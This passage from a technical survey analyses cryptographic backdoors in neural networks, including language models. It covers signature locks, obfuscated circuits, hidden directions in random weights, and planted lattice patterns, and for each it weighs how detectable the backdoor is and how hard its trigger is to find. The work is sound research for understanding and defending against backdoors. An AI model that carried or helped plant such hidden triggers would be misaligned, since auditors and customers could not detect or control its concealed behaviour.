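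Goldwasser and colleagues also describe ways to make the check less conspicuous. The planter can extend each signature with a record of the steps needed to verify it. The network then tests all the steps at once and confirms that every test passed, which takes only a fixed number of layers. For some lattice-based signatures, four layers are enough, so a network that already has four or more does not need to be deeper. These layers may look more like ordinary ones, but Goldwasser and colleagues do not prove that they are hard to spot.

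Draguns and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor of this kind for language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, Draguns's team compiled cryptographic functions into modules of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and wrote them directly into the weights. The backdoor is "unelicitable", meaning no polynomial-time adversary can make the model show the hidden behaviour, even with access to all the weights. Searching for prompts that make a model misbehave, a common safety test, would therefore not reveal it.

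However, the backdoor is not white-box undetectable. An auditor who noticed that part of a language model computes a cryptographic function could reject the model without learning the trigger. Kaneko proves that poisoned labels cannot install such a lock, so the planter must also write the weights directly.

As with the stored hash, this protection requires a long, random trigger. With the capital-city model's vocabulary, the trigger must be at least nine tokens long to allow 2¹²⁸ possibilities.

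### Hiding the circuit as well

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) uses program obfuscation to hide the check for the trigger. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. Ideally, someone who has the rewritten program could learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by running it. But in 2001 Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

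They also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), for circuits, which are programs made of AND, OR and NOT gates. An obfuscator achieves iO if, for any two circuits that have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can distinguish their obfuscated versions with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. For example, "x and y" always has the same value as "not (not-x or not-y)", and adding idle gates to the smaller circuit makes the two equally large.

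Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) does not immediately hide a backdoor, because an honest classifier and a backdoored one give different outputs on triggered inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues had concluded that iO's guarantees were too weak for white-box undetectability. Kalavasis and colleagues get around the problem with a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. Such generators exist if one-way functions exist.

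Suppose the generator turns 128-bit seeds into 256-bit strings. The planter adds a lock that stores a 256-bit target and opens only for an input containing a seed that produces this target. The proof compares three circuits:

| Circuit | Target in the lock | Does a key exist? |
|---|---|---|
| No lock | none | no |
| Dead lock | 256 truly random bits | almost certainly not |
| Live lock | the generator's output on a secret seed | yes, the secret seed |

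There are only 2¹²⁸ seeds for 2²⁵⁶ possible targets, so a random target has a matching seed with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. Almost certainly, then, no seed opens a dead lock, and its circuit computes the same function as the circuit with no lock. Once these two circuits are padded to equal size, their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. The circuits with the dead lock and the live lock differ only in the target, so an efficient test that separated them would break the generator. No efficient test can therefore distinguish the obfuscated circuit with the live lock from the obfuscated original with an advantage greater than the sum of two negligible advantages.

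The same argument shows that triggers are infeasible to find. If an efficient procedure could find an input that opens the live lock, it would have to succeed almost as often on the circuit with no lock, which is impossible because that circuit has no such input.

Kalavasis and colleagues explain why the generator could not be replaced with a hard logical formula that is satisfiable in backdoored models and unsatisfiable in honest ones. For any fixed satisfiable formula, some trivial algorithm already contains a satisfying assignment, so worst-case hardness is not enough. The planter needs to generate random instances that are hard on average, and pseudorandom generators provide a way to do this.

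The seed alone would activate the backdoor on any input, so a customer who saw it could reuse it. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore also require a valid signature on the rest of the input, which makes the backdoor non-replicable.

### From circuits back to networks

Kalavasis and colleagues convert the trained network into a circuit by rounding each input to k binary digits, then obfuscate the circuit and convert the result back into a network. If the original network's output changes by at most L per unit of change in the input, the conversion to a circuit changes the output by at most L/2ᵏ. With L = 100 and k = 20, this is about 0.0001. The seed and signature go into the input's least significant digits, so a trigger changes each number in the input only slightly.

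Text has no least significant digits to hide bits in, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues assume some other method of hiding them in a prompt, such as choosing between a word's usual spelling and a common typo. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would need a prompt with at least 128 suitable words. This version has no signature, so anyone who knew the hiding method and saw one triggered prompt could extract the seed and reuse it. Kalavasis and colleagues leave non-replicability for language models as an open question.

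### A hidden key and a hidden circuit

A hidden key makes triggers hard to produce, and a hidden circuit makes the backdoor hard to detect.

| Construction | What the weights show | Detection | Producing a trigger | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature check | the check and the verification key | easy | infeasible | one-way functions |
| Draguns and colleagues, language models | cryptographic modules | no proof of hardness | infeasible | security of the cryptographic functions used |
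| Kalavasis and colleagues, classifiers | an obfuscated network | infeasible | infeasible | one-way functions and iO |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, language models | an obfuscated network | infeasible | infeasible until someone sees a triggered prompt | one-way functions, iO and a way to hide bits in text |

In Kalavasis and colleagues' design, the secret signing key would stay hidden even without obfuscation. They write that an unobfuscated network would reveal it, but the formula for their circuit uses only the public verification key. The circuit also needs only the generator's output, not the seed. Someone who read the circuit would see that the model has a backdoor but could not use it.

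Obfuscation can hide a key too, though the argument again needs a one-way function. The toy loan model that stores its password openly behaves identically to one that stores the password's hash, provided no two passwords have the same hash. If the two models are padded to equal size, their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. Any efficient method for extracting the password from the obfuscated first model would therefore also work on the second, where it would reverse the hash.

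### Two objections to the obfuscated backdoor

Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honest models in this result must contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them contrived. Kalavasis and colleagues had argued in 2024 that companies have good reasons to obfuscate their models, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. They compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as binary code without the source code.

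The objection still limits what the theorem means for an audit, because the theorem shows only that an auditor cannot tell backdoored obfuscated models from honest obfuscated ones. A bank that ordered an ordinary network could refuse an obfuscated one without knowing whether it had a backdoor. If the bank settled for black-box access, the signature construction would already be undetectable. Obfuscation therefore helps the planter only if the customer insists on having the weights but accepts ones that nobody can interpret.

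Bogdanov and colleagues also object that iO is far from practical. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a Zero Knowledge podcast newsletter about an early implementation by the research team Machina iO, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. The roadmap of PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group that includes the team, targeted at least 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels contains 6,272 bits at eight bits per pixel.

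Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, estimate that their method speeds up one step of obfuscation by a factor of at least 2¹¹⁸. The paper's June 2026 revision still describes indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) as far from practical. Decryption, a separate step, still takes the most computation in their method.

### The assumptions in 2026

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October does not rule them out, because an algorithm can be faster than 2^(cn) and still take far more than polynomial time.

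Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem needs only one secure signature scheme, so it still holds if others are broken. For example, the quantum attack that Anthropic found on structured lattices threatens only schemes based on such lattices, and a planter could use hash-based signatures instead. But the planter has to choose a scheme before delivering the model. If someone breaks that scheme years later, an auditor who kept the weights could forge a trigger using the verification key they contain.

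The assumptions behind iO are less secure. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to build it from well-founded assumptions, but a large quantum computer would break their construction. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan report in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (2025, revised May 2026) that it is still an open question whether any form of iO can resist quantum computers. They add that all current lattice-based candidates rely on new assumptions, many of which are already known to be broken. Suegami and colleagues' method also needs a new lattice assumption, although they explain why one known attack does not apply to it.

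*Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) also rules out basing a quantum form of iO on any falsifiable assumption through black-box reductions. A falsifiable assumption is one that an efficient referee can test by playing a game against a would-be attacker, and a black-box reduction is a proof that uses an attacker only by running it.

If someone broke the form of iO that Kalavasis and colleagues use, auditors might be able to see the check that locks the backdoor in their models. Anyone trying to activate the backdoor would still need the seed and a valid signature.

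## Triggers hidden as a secret direction in random weights

A lock made from signatures or hashes is an extra circuit, which an auditor with the weights can see unless the planter obfuscates it. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to plant a backdoor without adding a circuit. Their method applies to networks whose first layer has random weights that training leaves unchanged. The planter tampers only with the distribution from which these weights are drawn, so that it contains a secret direction. Adding this direction to an input changes the network's output, yet efficient tests should not be able to distinguish the new distribution from the honest one.

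### Extra variance in a ReLU network

The simpler of their two networks has d inputs and one hidden layer of m ReLU units. Unit i has a list of d weights, gᵢ. The network averages the outputs of all the units and gives a positive answer, such as approving a loan, if the average exceeds a threshold τ. Training only sets τ. The weights come from one of two distributions:

honest weights: gᵢ ~ N(0, I_d)

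backdoored weights: gᵢ ~ N(0, I_d + θssᵀ)

The key s is a unit vector with d entries, only k of which are nonzero. To trigger the backdoor, the planter adds λs to the input, where the number λ sets the trigger's strength.

The trigger works because ReLU units turn negative totals into zero, so more variable totals produce a higher average output. If the totals follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. An ordinary input has length 1, which gives σ = 1 and an average of about 0.40. Suppose θ = 0.4, λ = 3, and the input does not overlap with the key. The variance of the totals rises to 1 + 3² × 1.4 = 13.6, so σ is about 3.7 and the average output is about 1.47. With 10,000 hidden units, chance moves the average for an ordinary input by only about 0.006, so 1.47 is far above any threshold that could separate ordinary inputs. The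 key can only raise the average, so it can turn a rejection into an approval but not the reverse.

### Detecting the key means solving sparse PCA

The weights of each hidden unit correspond to one sparse PCA sample. Someone with an efficient detector for this backdoor could therefore solve sparse PCA by using m samples as the weights, setting τ in the usual way, and running the detector on the resulting network. The detector would have the same advantage on sparse PCA as it has on the backdoor.

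This argument protects the planter only if sparse PCA is hard for the chosen parameters. Goldwasser and colleagues state that it is hard, assuming the planted clique conjecture, when m is proportional to d, k is at most √d and θ is at most a constant. Known tests contradict this for some values in that range. If k grows like d^0.4, the best methods for sparse directions need a θ of only about d^−0.1, ignoring logarithmic factors, so they detect any constant θ once d is large enough.

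If k is close to √d, ordinary PCA sets the limit instead, because it detects any θ above √(d/m). With d = 10,000 and m = 40,000, this threshold is 0.5. At θ = 0.8, the largest sample variance in any direction is about 2.36, compared with 2.25 for weights without a backdoor, a difference much larger than the random variation. The planter must therefore keep θ below both thresholds. Since the construction requires λ > 1/θ, a smaller θ means a longer trigger.

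Even with suitable parameters, the bound on a detector's advantage is only o(1), so the advantage shrinks to zero as d grows, but not necessarily fast enough to be cryptographically negligible. For example, an advantage of 1/log₂ d, or about 0.075 for d = 10,000, would satisfy this bound. With that advantage, an auditor who had a few hundred models from the same supplier could tell fairly reliably whether the supplier had planted backdoors in them.

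### Half-integers in a cosine network

The other network uses cosines instead of ReLUs, a standard design called random Fourier features. Unit i outputs

cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the weighted total of the input entries and bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Honest weights again come from N(0, I_d). Any standard method for learning a linear classifier can train the output weights, and the answer is the sign of the weighted sum of the units' outputs.

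In the backdoored network, the planter draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as −1.5, 0.5 or 2.5. Adding the key s to the input shifts every cosine by half a turn, plus some number of whole turns. For example, a unit with ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ = 0.1 outputs cos(36°) = 0.81, but if the key adds 2.5, it outputs cos(936°) = −0.81. Every unit's output changes sign, so the answer changes too, unless the weighted sum was almost zero.

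A key s with n nonzero entries has length 2√n, so if n = 100, the products ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ have a standard deviation of about 20 in both honest and backdoored networks. The products can take any value in an honest network, but in a backdoored one they lie in thin layers around the half-integers, which is why researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The backdoored weights look like ordinary Gaussian noise in directions perpendicular to the key.

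Finding these layers is a form of a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). The solver receives many pairs (y, z), in which y is a list of n independent draws from a bell curve, and has to decide which rule produced z:

random pairs: z is uniform between 0 and 1

planted pairs: z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1)

Here u is a secret direction of length 1, γ is a scale factor of at least 2√n, e is a small Gaussian error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. Without the mod 1 step, ordinary regression would find u. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that CLWE is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices.

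To turn CLWE pairs into network weights, one keeps only the pairs with z close to ½ and uses their y as the weights. In planted pairs, γ⟨y, u⟩ is then close to a half-integer, so y has the same distribution as backdoored weights with the key s = γu. In random pairs, y is still Gaussian noise. An efficient detector for the backdoor would therefore solve CLWE.

The planter can make the key sparse by using this distribution for only n of the d inputs and ordinary Gaussian weights for the rest. Goldwasser and colleagues let n be as small as d^(1/c) for any constant c, but the lattice problem then has only n dimensions. With d = 10,000, a key that changes 100 entries relies on the hardness of a lattice problem in 100 dimensions. If the key changes only 10 entries, the problem has 10 dimensions, and finding short vectors is easy.

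### Changing the output without the key

Under their assumptions, these proofs show only that an efficient auditor cannot tell whether a network has a key. Someone without the key may still be able to control the output, because working triggers could be easy to find in both honest and backdoored networks.

In the ReLU network, the key gives the planter no real power that others lack. Most of the rise in the average from 0.40 to 1.47 comes from making the input longer, not from the planted variance. Adding a vector of length 3 in almost any other direction raises the average to about 1.26, even in a network with no backdoor, and increasing a single input entry by 3.55 raises it to 1.47. An outsider who has the weights can do better by averaging the units' weight lists and adding a multiple of the result to the input. With 10,000 inputs and 10,000 units, a change of length 1.3 in this direction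 is enough to reach 1.47. Goldwasser and colleagues present this network as a demonstration of their method and did not try to optimise it.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" argues that the cosine network's key is more powerful than any natural weakness, because it changes the input by only about d^ε for some small ε > 0, whereas natural adversarial examples require a change of about √d. However, √d comes from a general upper limit on how far a typical input is from the boundary of any non-trivial classifier, so a particular classifier may be much easier to fool.

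Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn noticed that an efficient outsider can find better adversarial examples for the CLWE construction than the backdoor key provides. Bogdanov and colleagues, who report this observation, measure a backdoor's strength by comparing the best adversarial examples from these two sources. The CLWE construction has a strength below 1.

The cosine network is very sensitive to random changes in its input. If someone adds a random vector of length r to an input, the correlation between the units' old and new outputs falls to exp(−2π²r²). At r = 1 this is about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so the new answer is practically unrelated to the old one and differs from it about half the time. An outsider who tries a few random vectors of length 1 will usually find one that changes the answer. Such a vector is much shorter than a key with 100 nonzero entries, which has length 20.

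The key still has one advantage, which is that the same change works on nearly every input. A random vector of length 1 reverses only about half of the answers. In a network of the prescribed width without the backdoor, no vector reverses nearly all of them, because nearly all of the units' products with that vector would have to be close to half-integers. An efficient method for finding such a vector in backdoored networks would therefore detect the backdoor and solve CLWE. However, an outsider who sees an altered input next to the original can work out the key.

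| | ReLU network | Cosine network |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored weights along the key | extra variance θ | products close to half-integers |
| Effect of adding the key | raises the average output | reverses the sign of every unit's output |
| Detecting the backdoor | as hard as sparse PCA | at least as hard as CLWE |
| Changing one answer without the key | easy | easy |
| Finding one change that works on nearly every input | easy | infeasible if CLWE is hard |

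### Planting a direction in a trained classifier

In May 2026, Choudhary and colleagues extended the ReLU construction to pretrained image classifiers. They modify some columns of the weight matrices in the last, fully connected layers, where each column contains the weights leading into one unit. For an original column w, they define

reference column: w + η

backdoored column: w + η + ξs

where η is Gaussian noise with variance τ² in every entry, s is a secret sparse direction, and ξ is a random number with variance σ², drawn separately for each column. The trigger is a faint pattern added to the image, which the earlier layers of the network convert into a signal along s.

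The proof holds even if the detector knows the original column w. The detector can then subtract w and divide by τ to get a sample from N(0, I_d) in the reference model or from N(0, I_d + θssᵀ) in the backdoored model, with θ = σ²/τ². Telling these two distributions apart is again sparse PCA, with one sample per modified column. If sparse PCA is hard for the chosen parameters, every efficient detector's advantage is again o(1), but not necessarily negligible.

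The proof is less complete for networks with several modified layers, because the values of ξ in one layer determine the secret direction in the next. Choudhary and colleagues argue that no efficient detector can exploit this link, since it would first have to recover the earlier direction. But a detector might conceivably benefit from the link without recovering either direction. This gap does not affect the proof for networks with a single modified layer.

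The paper's sparse PCA assumption also fails when k is about √d. It assumes detection is hard for any θ that grows more slowly than k√(log d / t), where t is the number of samples. At k = √d, this limit is √(log d) times the threshold for ordinary PCA, √(d/t). With d = t = 10,000, the limit is about 3, while ordinary PCA works above 1. A θ that grows like √(d/t) × (log d)^¼ therefore satisfies the assumption, but ordinary PCA detects the secret direction. Requiring θ to stay below √(d/t) as well would fix this.

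### Tests on nine configurations

Choudhary and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier on three image datasets: CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). They made ten backdoored models and ten reference models for each of the nine combinations. The table gives the range of average results across the three datasets.

| Classifier | Accuracy lost, in percentage points | Triggered images assigned to the target class |
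|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 5.9–7.9 | 75–99.5% |
| ResNet-18, a larger convolutional network | 7.0–9.1 | 61–93.5% |
| Vision transformer | 0.2–1.4 | 71–99.6% |

They then ran three scanners that try to reconstruct a trigger: Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN. The scanners' mean advantage in telling backdoored models from reference models was 0.12. FeatureRE mostly flagged either every model in a configuration or none, and had a mean advantage of 0.01. Neural Cleanse's mean of 0.14 is about what guessing would produce, because the calculation ignores the sign of each difference and uses only ten models of each kind. UNICORN did somewhat better, flagging 28 of the 90 backdoored models and 15 of the 90 reference models.

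For some classifiers, the loss of accuracy reveals the backdoor better than any of the scanners does. The noise alone lowers accuracy by at most 0.24 percentage points, so the planted direction causes nearly all of the loss. On SVHN, the ResNet-18 reference models classify 94.3 per cent of images correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while the backdoored ones average 85.2 per cent. An auditor with test images could identify many of the backdoored models just by measuring accuracy. The vision transformers lose too little accuracy for this to work well.

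The easy test does not contradict the theorem, because the planted signal in these experiments is much stronger than the theorem allows. For a ResNet-18 with ten modified columns, k√(log d / t) is about 17 and the threshold for ordinary PCA is about 7, but the experiments used θ between about 9,000 and 26,000. A detector with access to the original weights could add up the squared changes in the modified columns, which would be at least 19 times larger on average than from noise alone.

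The theorem does not cover the models that Choudhary and colleagues tested, so the scanner results are evidence only about those three scanners. They defend their choice by noting that θ/k does not systematically increase with layer size, which is compatible with the theorem's condition as d grows. But the smallest θ/k they used for ResNet-18 is 419. With ten modified columns, θ would fall below k√(log d / t) only in a layer with more than 10^760,000 inputs.

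### Whether a noisy copy counts as clean

Under the theorem, noisy copies of the original classifier count as clean. Eggen and colleagues object that such copies do not arise naturally. Choudhary and colleagues reply that a sound detector has to accept any clean model, noisy or not. Their reply works only if the noise does not change the classifier's predictions.

To show that the copies are clean, they prove that noise cannot change a prediction if the top class leads by more than twice the largest change the noise makes to any class's score. In their experiments, the noisy copies agreed with the originals on 97.2 to 99.97 per cent of test images.

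Even so, if honest suppliers never add such noise, a bank could reject any weights that contain it. The noise is small and affects only a few columns, so it may be difficult to recognise without the original weights. The objection exposes a gap between the theorem and a real audit but does not provide a way to detect the backdoor.

Eggen and colleagues avoid the added noise by strengthening a direction that a trained classifier already uses to separate two classes. They only conjecture that this change is hard to detect. Their triggers also fooled the unmodified classifiers in up to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of classes, so an outsider might not need the backdoor to control the output.

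## Backdoors that no test can detect and whose trigger is hard to find

Outsiders without the planter's key can still change the answers of both random-weight networks built by Goldwasser and colleagues. Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor without this weakness for a class of deep networks. They prove that no test, however long it runs, can reliably detect whether someone planted a trigger. They also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that nobody without the key can efficiently find a trigger of comparable strength. The toy loan model with 100 random weights was a simplified version of their construction.

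### Planting a pattern in a random matrix

The network computes

F(x) = g(Ax)

where the input x is a list of n whole numbers, A is a matrix with m rows of n random weights, and g stands for all the later layers. Since m is much smaller than n, the first layer compresses the input. The trainer draws A from a bell curve and freezes it, so training changes only g. Random matrices of this kind are a common way to shrink data, because they roughly preserve the distance between inputs chosen without looking at A.

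The trigger is a pattern z of n entries, each +1 or −1, for which all m weighted totals in Az are almost zero. As in the toy model, adding z to an input x hardly changes the output, because A(x + z) = Ax + Az and Az is almost zero. In cryptography, a collision is a pair of different inputs with the same or nearly the same output.

The planter chooses each entry of z by a coin toss. For each row, the planter then draws Gaussian weights and shifts them all slightly, up or down according to z, so that their inner product with z lands within κ√n of zero. Without the shift, the inner product would typically be about √n in size, so κ measures how much smaller the shift makes it.

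When n = 10,000 and m = 100, an ordinary total is about 100, and shifting each weight by only about 0.01 cancels it. Under the theorem, κ can be as small as a constant times 2^(−n/m). If the constant is 2, every planted total is within 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸ of zero.

### Why the distribution hardly changes

The planter could have reached the same matrix from any pattern that works for it, so matrices with more working patterns come up more often. If N(A) is the number of working patterns for A, then

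planted density of A = honest density of A × N(A) / (average N for honest matrices)

Planting therefore favours a matrix with 12 working patterns over one with 10 by a factor of 1.2. If every matrix had the same number, planting would not change the distribution.

In the example, an honest matrix has about 2 × 10²⁰ working patterns on average. To measure how much this number, N, varies between matrices, Bogdanov and colleagues calculate how often two patterns both work for the same matrix. Two random patterns typically agree in about 5,050 or 4,950 of the 10,000 places, which gives their totals a correlation ρ of about ±0.01. If one pattern works for a row, the other's chance of working rises by a factor of about 1/√(1 − ρ²), or 1.00005. Over 100 rows, this factor becomes 1.005. The average of N² is then about 1.005 times the square of the average N, so N typically varies by about 7 per cent.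 Patterns that agree almost everywhere are much more strongly correlated, but such pairs are too rare to matter.

Because N varies so little, the total variation distance between planted and honest matrices is at most of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. In the example, it is below 0.05. The planter trains the later layers exactly as an honest trainer would, so the same bound holds for the whole network.

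Summing the squared weights is a simple test that comes close to this limit. Fixing a row's total on z removes one direction of random variation, which lowers the sum by about 1 per row. In the example, planting lowers the average sum of 1,000,000 by 100, but the sum's standard deviation is about 1,400, so the test's advantage is 0.03. This is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, but an auditor would have to pool about 2,000 networks, each with its own planted pattern, to detect the planting with about 95 per cent reliability. The planter can make this harder by choosing a larger ratio n/m.

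An auditor with unlimited time could try all 2^10,000 patterns and would find around 2 × 10²⁰ working triggers, whether or not anyone had planted one. The exact count would hardly help the auditor tell planted matrices from honest ones, because planted matrices have on average only 0.5 per cent more working patterns. No other test can do better than this count, since the probability densities of planted and honest matrices differ only by the factor N(A).

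### Patterns that exist and patterns that algorithms find

A bounded auditor needs to find only one of these patterns. With a single row of weights, this is the number balancing problem, where the goal is to choose signs for n random numbers so that their sum is as close to zero as possible. Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp's 1982 method repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference, which gives them opposite signs. The four weights in the earlier toy example have sizes 2.50, 1.27, 0.83 and 0.41. The first step leaves 1.23, 0.83 and 0.41, the second leaves 0.41 and 0.40, and the third leaves 0.01. The resulting pattern is the one given in that example, with all its signs reversed.

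With many numbers, signs with κ near 2^(−n) exist, but the method only reaches about 2^(−c log² n) for some constant c. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, prove that if certain lattice problems are hard enough, no polynomial-time algorithm can do much better.

With several rows, the same signs must balance every row at once, which is the symmetric binary perceptron problem. Solutions exist down to κ near 2^(−n/m), but the best efficient algorithms, which originate in work by Nikhil Bansal and Joel Spencer, only reach κ of about √(m/n).

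*Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) gives one such algorithm, called Cool. In its simplest form, it reads the matrix one column at a time and gives each column the sign that keeps the running sum of columns shorter. The length of this sum settles at around 0.63m, which in the example is 63, or about 6 per row. Adding more columns does not shorten it further, although far better solutions then exist.

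| With n = 10,000 and m = 100 | κ | Typical total for a row |
|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 1 | 100 |
| Efficient algorithms | about √(m/n) = 0.1 | 10 |
| Ruled out by lattice assumptions, for large m | below about 1/√n = 0.01 | below 1 |
| Best existing patterns, including the planted one | about 2^(−n/m) ≈ 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻²⁸ |

Neither a known algorithm nor the lattice proof settles whether the problem is hard in the range between the second and third rows. The 2025 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues gives other evidence that it is. It proves that groups of good solutions never lie at certain intermediate angles to one another. An algorithm whose answer changes only gradually as the matrix changes would have to produce groups at those angles, so the result rules out a class of algorithms that, like Cool, commit to one column at a time. Other kinds of algorithm might still succeed in this range,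 but the planted pattern is far beyond it.

### From a collision to a lattice problem

Suppose an outsider finds two inputs, x and x′, with nearly the same output. If the later layers never bring two signals much closer together, Ax and Ax′ must also be close. The difference w = x − x′ is then a nonzero list of whole numbers for which Aw is almost zero.

Such a w would help solve Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), the problem behind Goldwasser and colleagues' cosine network. Each column of A comes with a label. Either all the labels are random, or each is the fractional part of the column's product with a secret vector, plus a small error. The solver multiplies each label by the matching entry of w and adds up the results. If there is a secret vector, the sum equals its product with Aw, plus some small errors and a whole number. Because Aw is almost zero, the sum is close to a whole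 number. If the labels are random, the fractional part of the sum is random too. The sum is therefore within ¼ of a whole number almost always in the first case and half the time in the second, so checking for this distinguishes the two cases with an advantage of about 0.5.

Vafa and Vaikuntanathan reduce directly from lattice problems. They start with an arbitrary lattice in m dimensions and draw n random points, spread widely enough that each point's position within its lattice cell is almost uniform. These positions form a random matrix that contains almost no information about the lattice. If an algorithm finds signs that balance this matrix, applying those signs to the original points and adding them up gives a result close to a lattice vector that is shorter than the vectors that originally described the lattice. Repeating this produces shorter and shorter vectors.

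For several rows, their proof assumes that at least one of three standard lattice problems has no polynomial-time algorithm, even for getting within a polynomial factor of the best answer. One of the three is to find a full set of short, independent vectors in any given lattice. For a single row, they need the stronger assumption that these problems take nearly 2^√d steps in d dimensions, even when much worse approximations are allowed. The best known algorithms take roughly that long. Bogdanov and colleagues state their own assumption as the hardness of Learning With Errors, a problem that also underlies encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

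These proofs are about honest matrices, but the outsider has a planted one. In the example, the bound on how much N varies implies that an outsider who succeeds with probability p on planted matrices succeeds with probability at least p²/1.005 on honest ones. For p = 0.01, that is about one in 10,000, which is still too often if the lattice problem is hard. A total variation distance of 0.05 would not be enough to show this, because it would allow an outsider to succeed on 1 per cent of planted matrices and on no honest ones.

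But the lattice has only m dimensions, one for each row of A. In the example m is 100, and existing algorithms can find good approximations to short vectors in 100 dimensions, so the proof gives little assurance that triggers are hard to find at this size. They may still be very hard to find, because the proof doesn't show that an easy lattice problem makes finding them easy. The evidence that they are hard to find in the example has to be that known algorithms fail to balance such matrices. A planter who wanted 1,000 dimensions with the same ratio n/m would need a network with 100,000 inputs.

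### The strength of the backdoor

For collisions, a backdoor's strength is the smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest difference that the planter's trigger produces. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the strength is at least about

(a/b) × 2^(n/m) / √(nm)

leaving out constants and a small power of m. The fraction a/b depends on the later layers, which must be bi-Lipschitz. This means that they multiply the distance between any two signals by at least a and at most b, where a is greater than zero.

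If the later layers preserve distances exactly, the guaranteed strength in the example is about 10²⁷, but the guarantee weakens as networks get deeper. Bogdanov and colleagues use leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative totals by a small number, commonly 0.01, instead of setting them to zero. Each layer of these units might bring one pair of signals 100 times closer together and leave another pair unchanged. The guarantee therefore falls by a factor of 100 per layer, to about 10⁷ for ten layers and below 1 for fourteen, even if the weight matrices preserve distances exactly.

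In *Backdoors in ML*, a lecture on the construction, Vafa (2026) says that it has no hard limit on depth. This is true in general because a larger ratio n/m can make up for more layers. The actual strength may also be much higher than the guarantee, which assumes that every layer shrinks the outsider's collision as much as possible.

### Tests on small matrices

Bogdanov and colleagues also planted patterns in matrices with 100 columns and ran three quick algorithms to look for competing solutions with entries −1, 0 and +1. The first picks the shortest column. The second is the Cool algorithm. The third uses linear algebra to find a list of real numbers that A maps to zero, then keeps only their signs. They ran the last two 100 times each and kept the best result. The table gives the size of Az for each solution z. The values appear to be scaled so that a random pattern would score between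 about 0.3 and 0.55, depending on the number of rows.

| Rows | Planted pattern | Shortest column | Cool | Signs of an exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The best algorithm found patterns only four to eleven times closer to zero than a random pattern. The planted pattern was 200 to 400 million times closer to zero than the algorithm's best.

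A fourth algorithm, the lattice reduction method LLL, is the most serious threat when κ is very small. The planted pattern then corresponds to an unusually short vector in a lattice, the kind LLL is designed to find. If κ is larger, many other patterns do about as well and the planted one no longer stands out. In tests with up to 50 columns and a ratio n/m of 10/3, LLL failed to find the planted pattern when κ was at least 10^(−m/3), or 10⁻⁵ for m = 15 rows. According to the paper, rounding errors should defeat LLL at any κ once there are more than 50 columns. That seems optimistic for the planter, because an auditor can run lattice reduction with higher precision, and stronger methods than LLL exist. Lattices in 100 dimensions are small enough for those methods, so they might well find the planted patterns in the table.

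Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that these tests also fall outside the range where the backdoor is statistically undetectable. With 100 columns and 10 rows, honest matrices have working patterns only down to a κ of about 2⁻¹⁰, or 0.001, but the tests used a κ of about 10⁻⁹. The expected number of patterns that work at that κ in an honest matrix is about 10⁻⁶¹. Anyone who found the planted pattern would therefore have proof of tampering, unlike in the example with 10,000 inputs.

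The authors suggest that efficient tests may still be unable to detect such backdoors. They ran a standard test on the weights in each row of a planted matrix with 30 rows and found nothing unusual. This is weak evidence, because the test checks only whether the weights follow a bell curve. Planting shifts each weight by about 0.1 and leaves the curve almost unchanged, so the test would probably miss it.

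They also built a working network for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing. Its first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and a simple classifier applied to that layer's output is right about 89 per cent of the time, compared with at most 84 per cent for purely linear models. The trigger works, but n/m is only about 3. At that ratio, a test that used only the sum of the squared weights would have an advantage of about 0.16 if κ is small. They leave a precise estimate of the total variation distance to future work.

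### Which networks qualify

A customer has to accept a first layer of frozen Gaussian weights that the supplier chose. Training the layer further would damage the trigger. In the example, randomly changing each weight by one millionth would raise the totals from 10⁻²⁸ to about 10⁻⁴.

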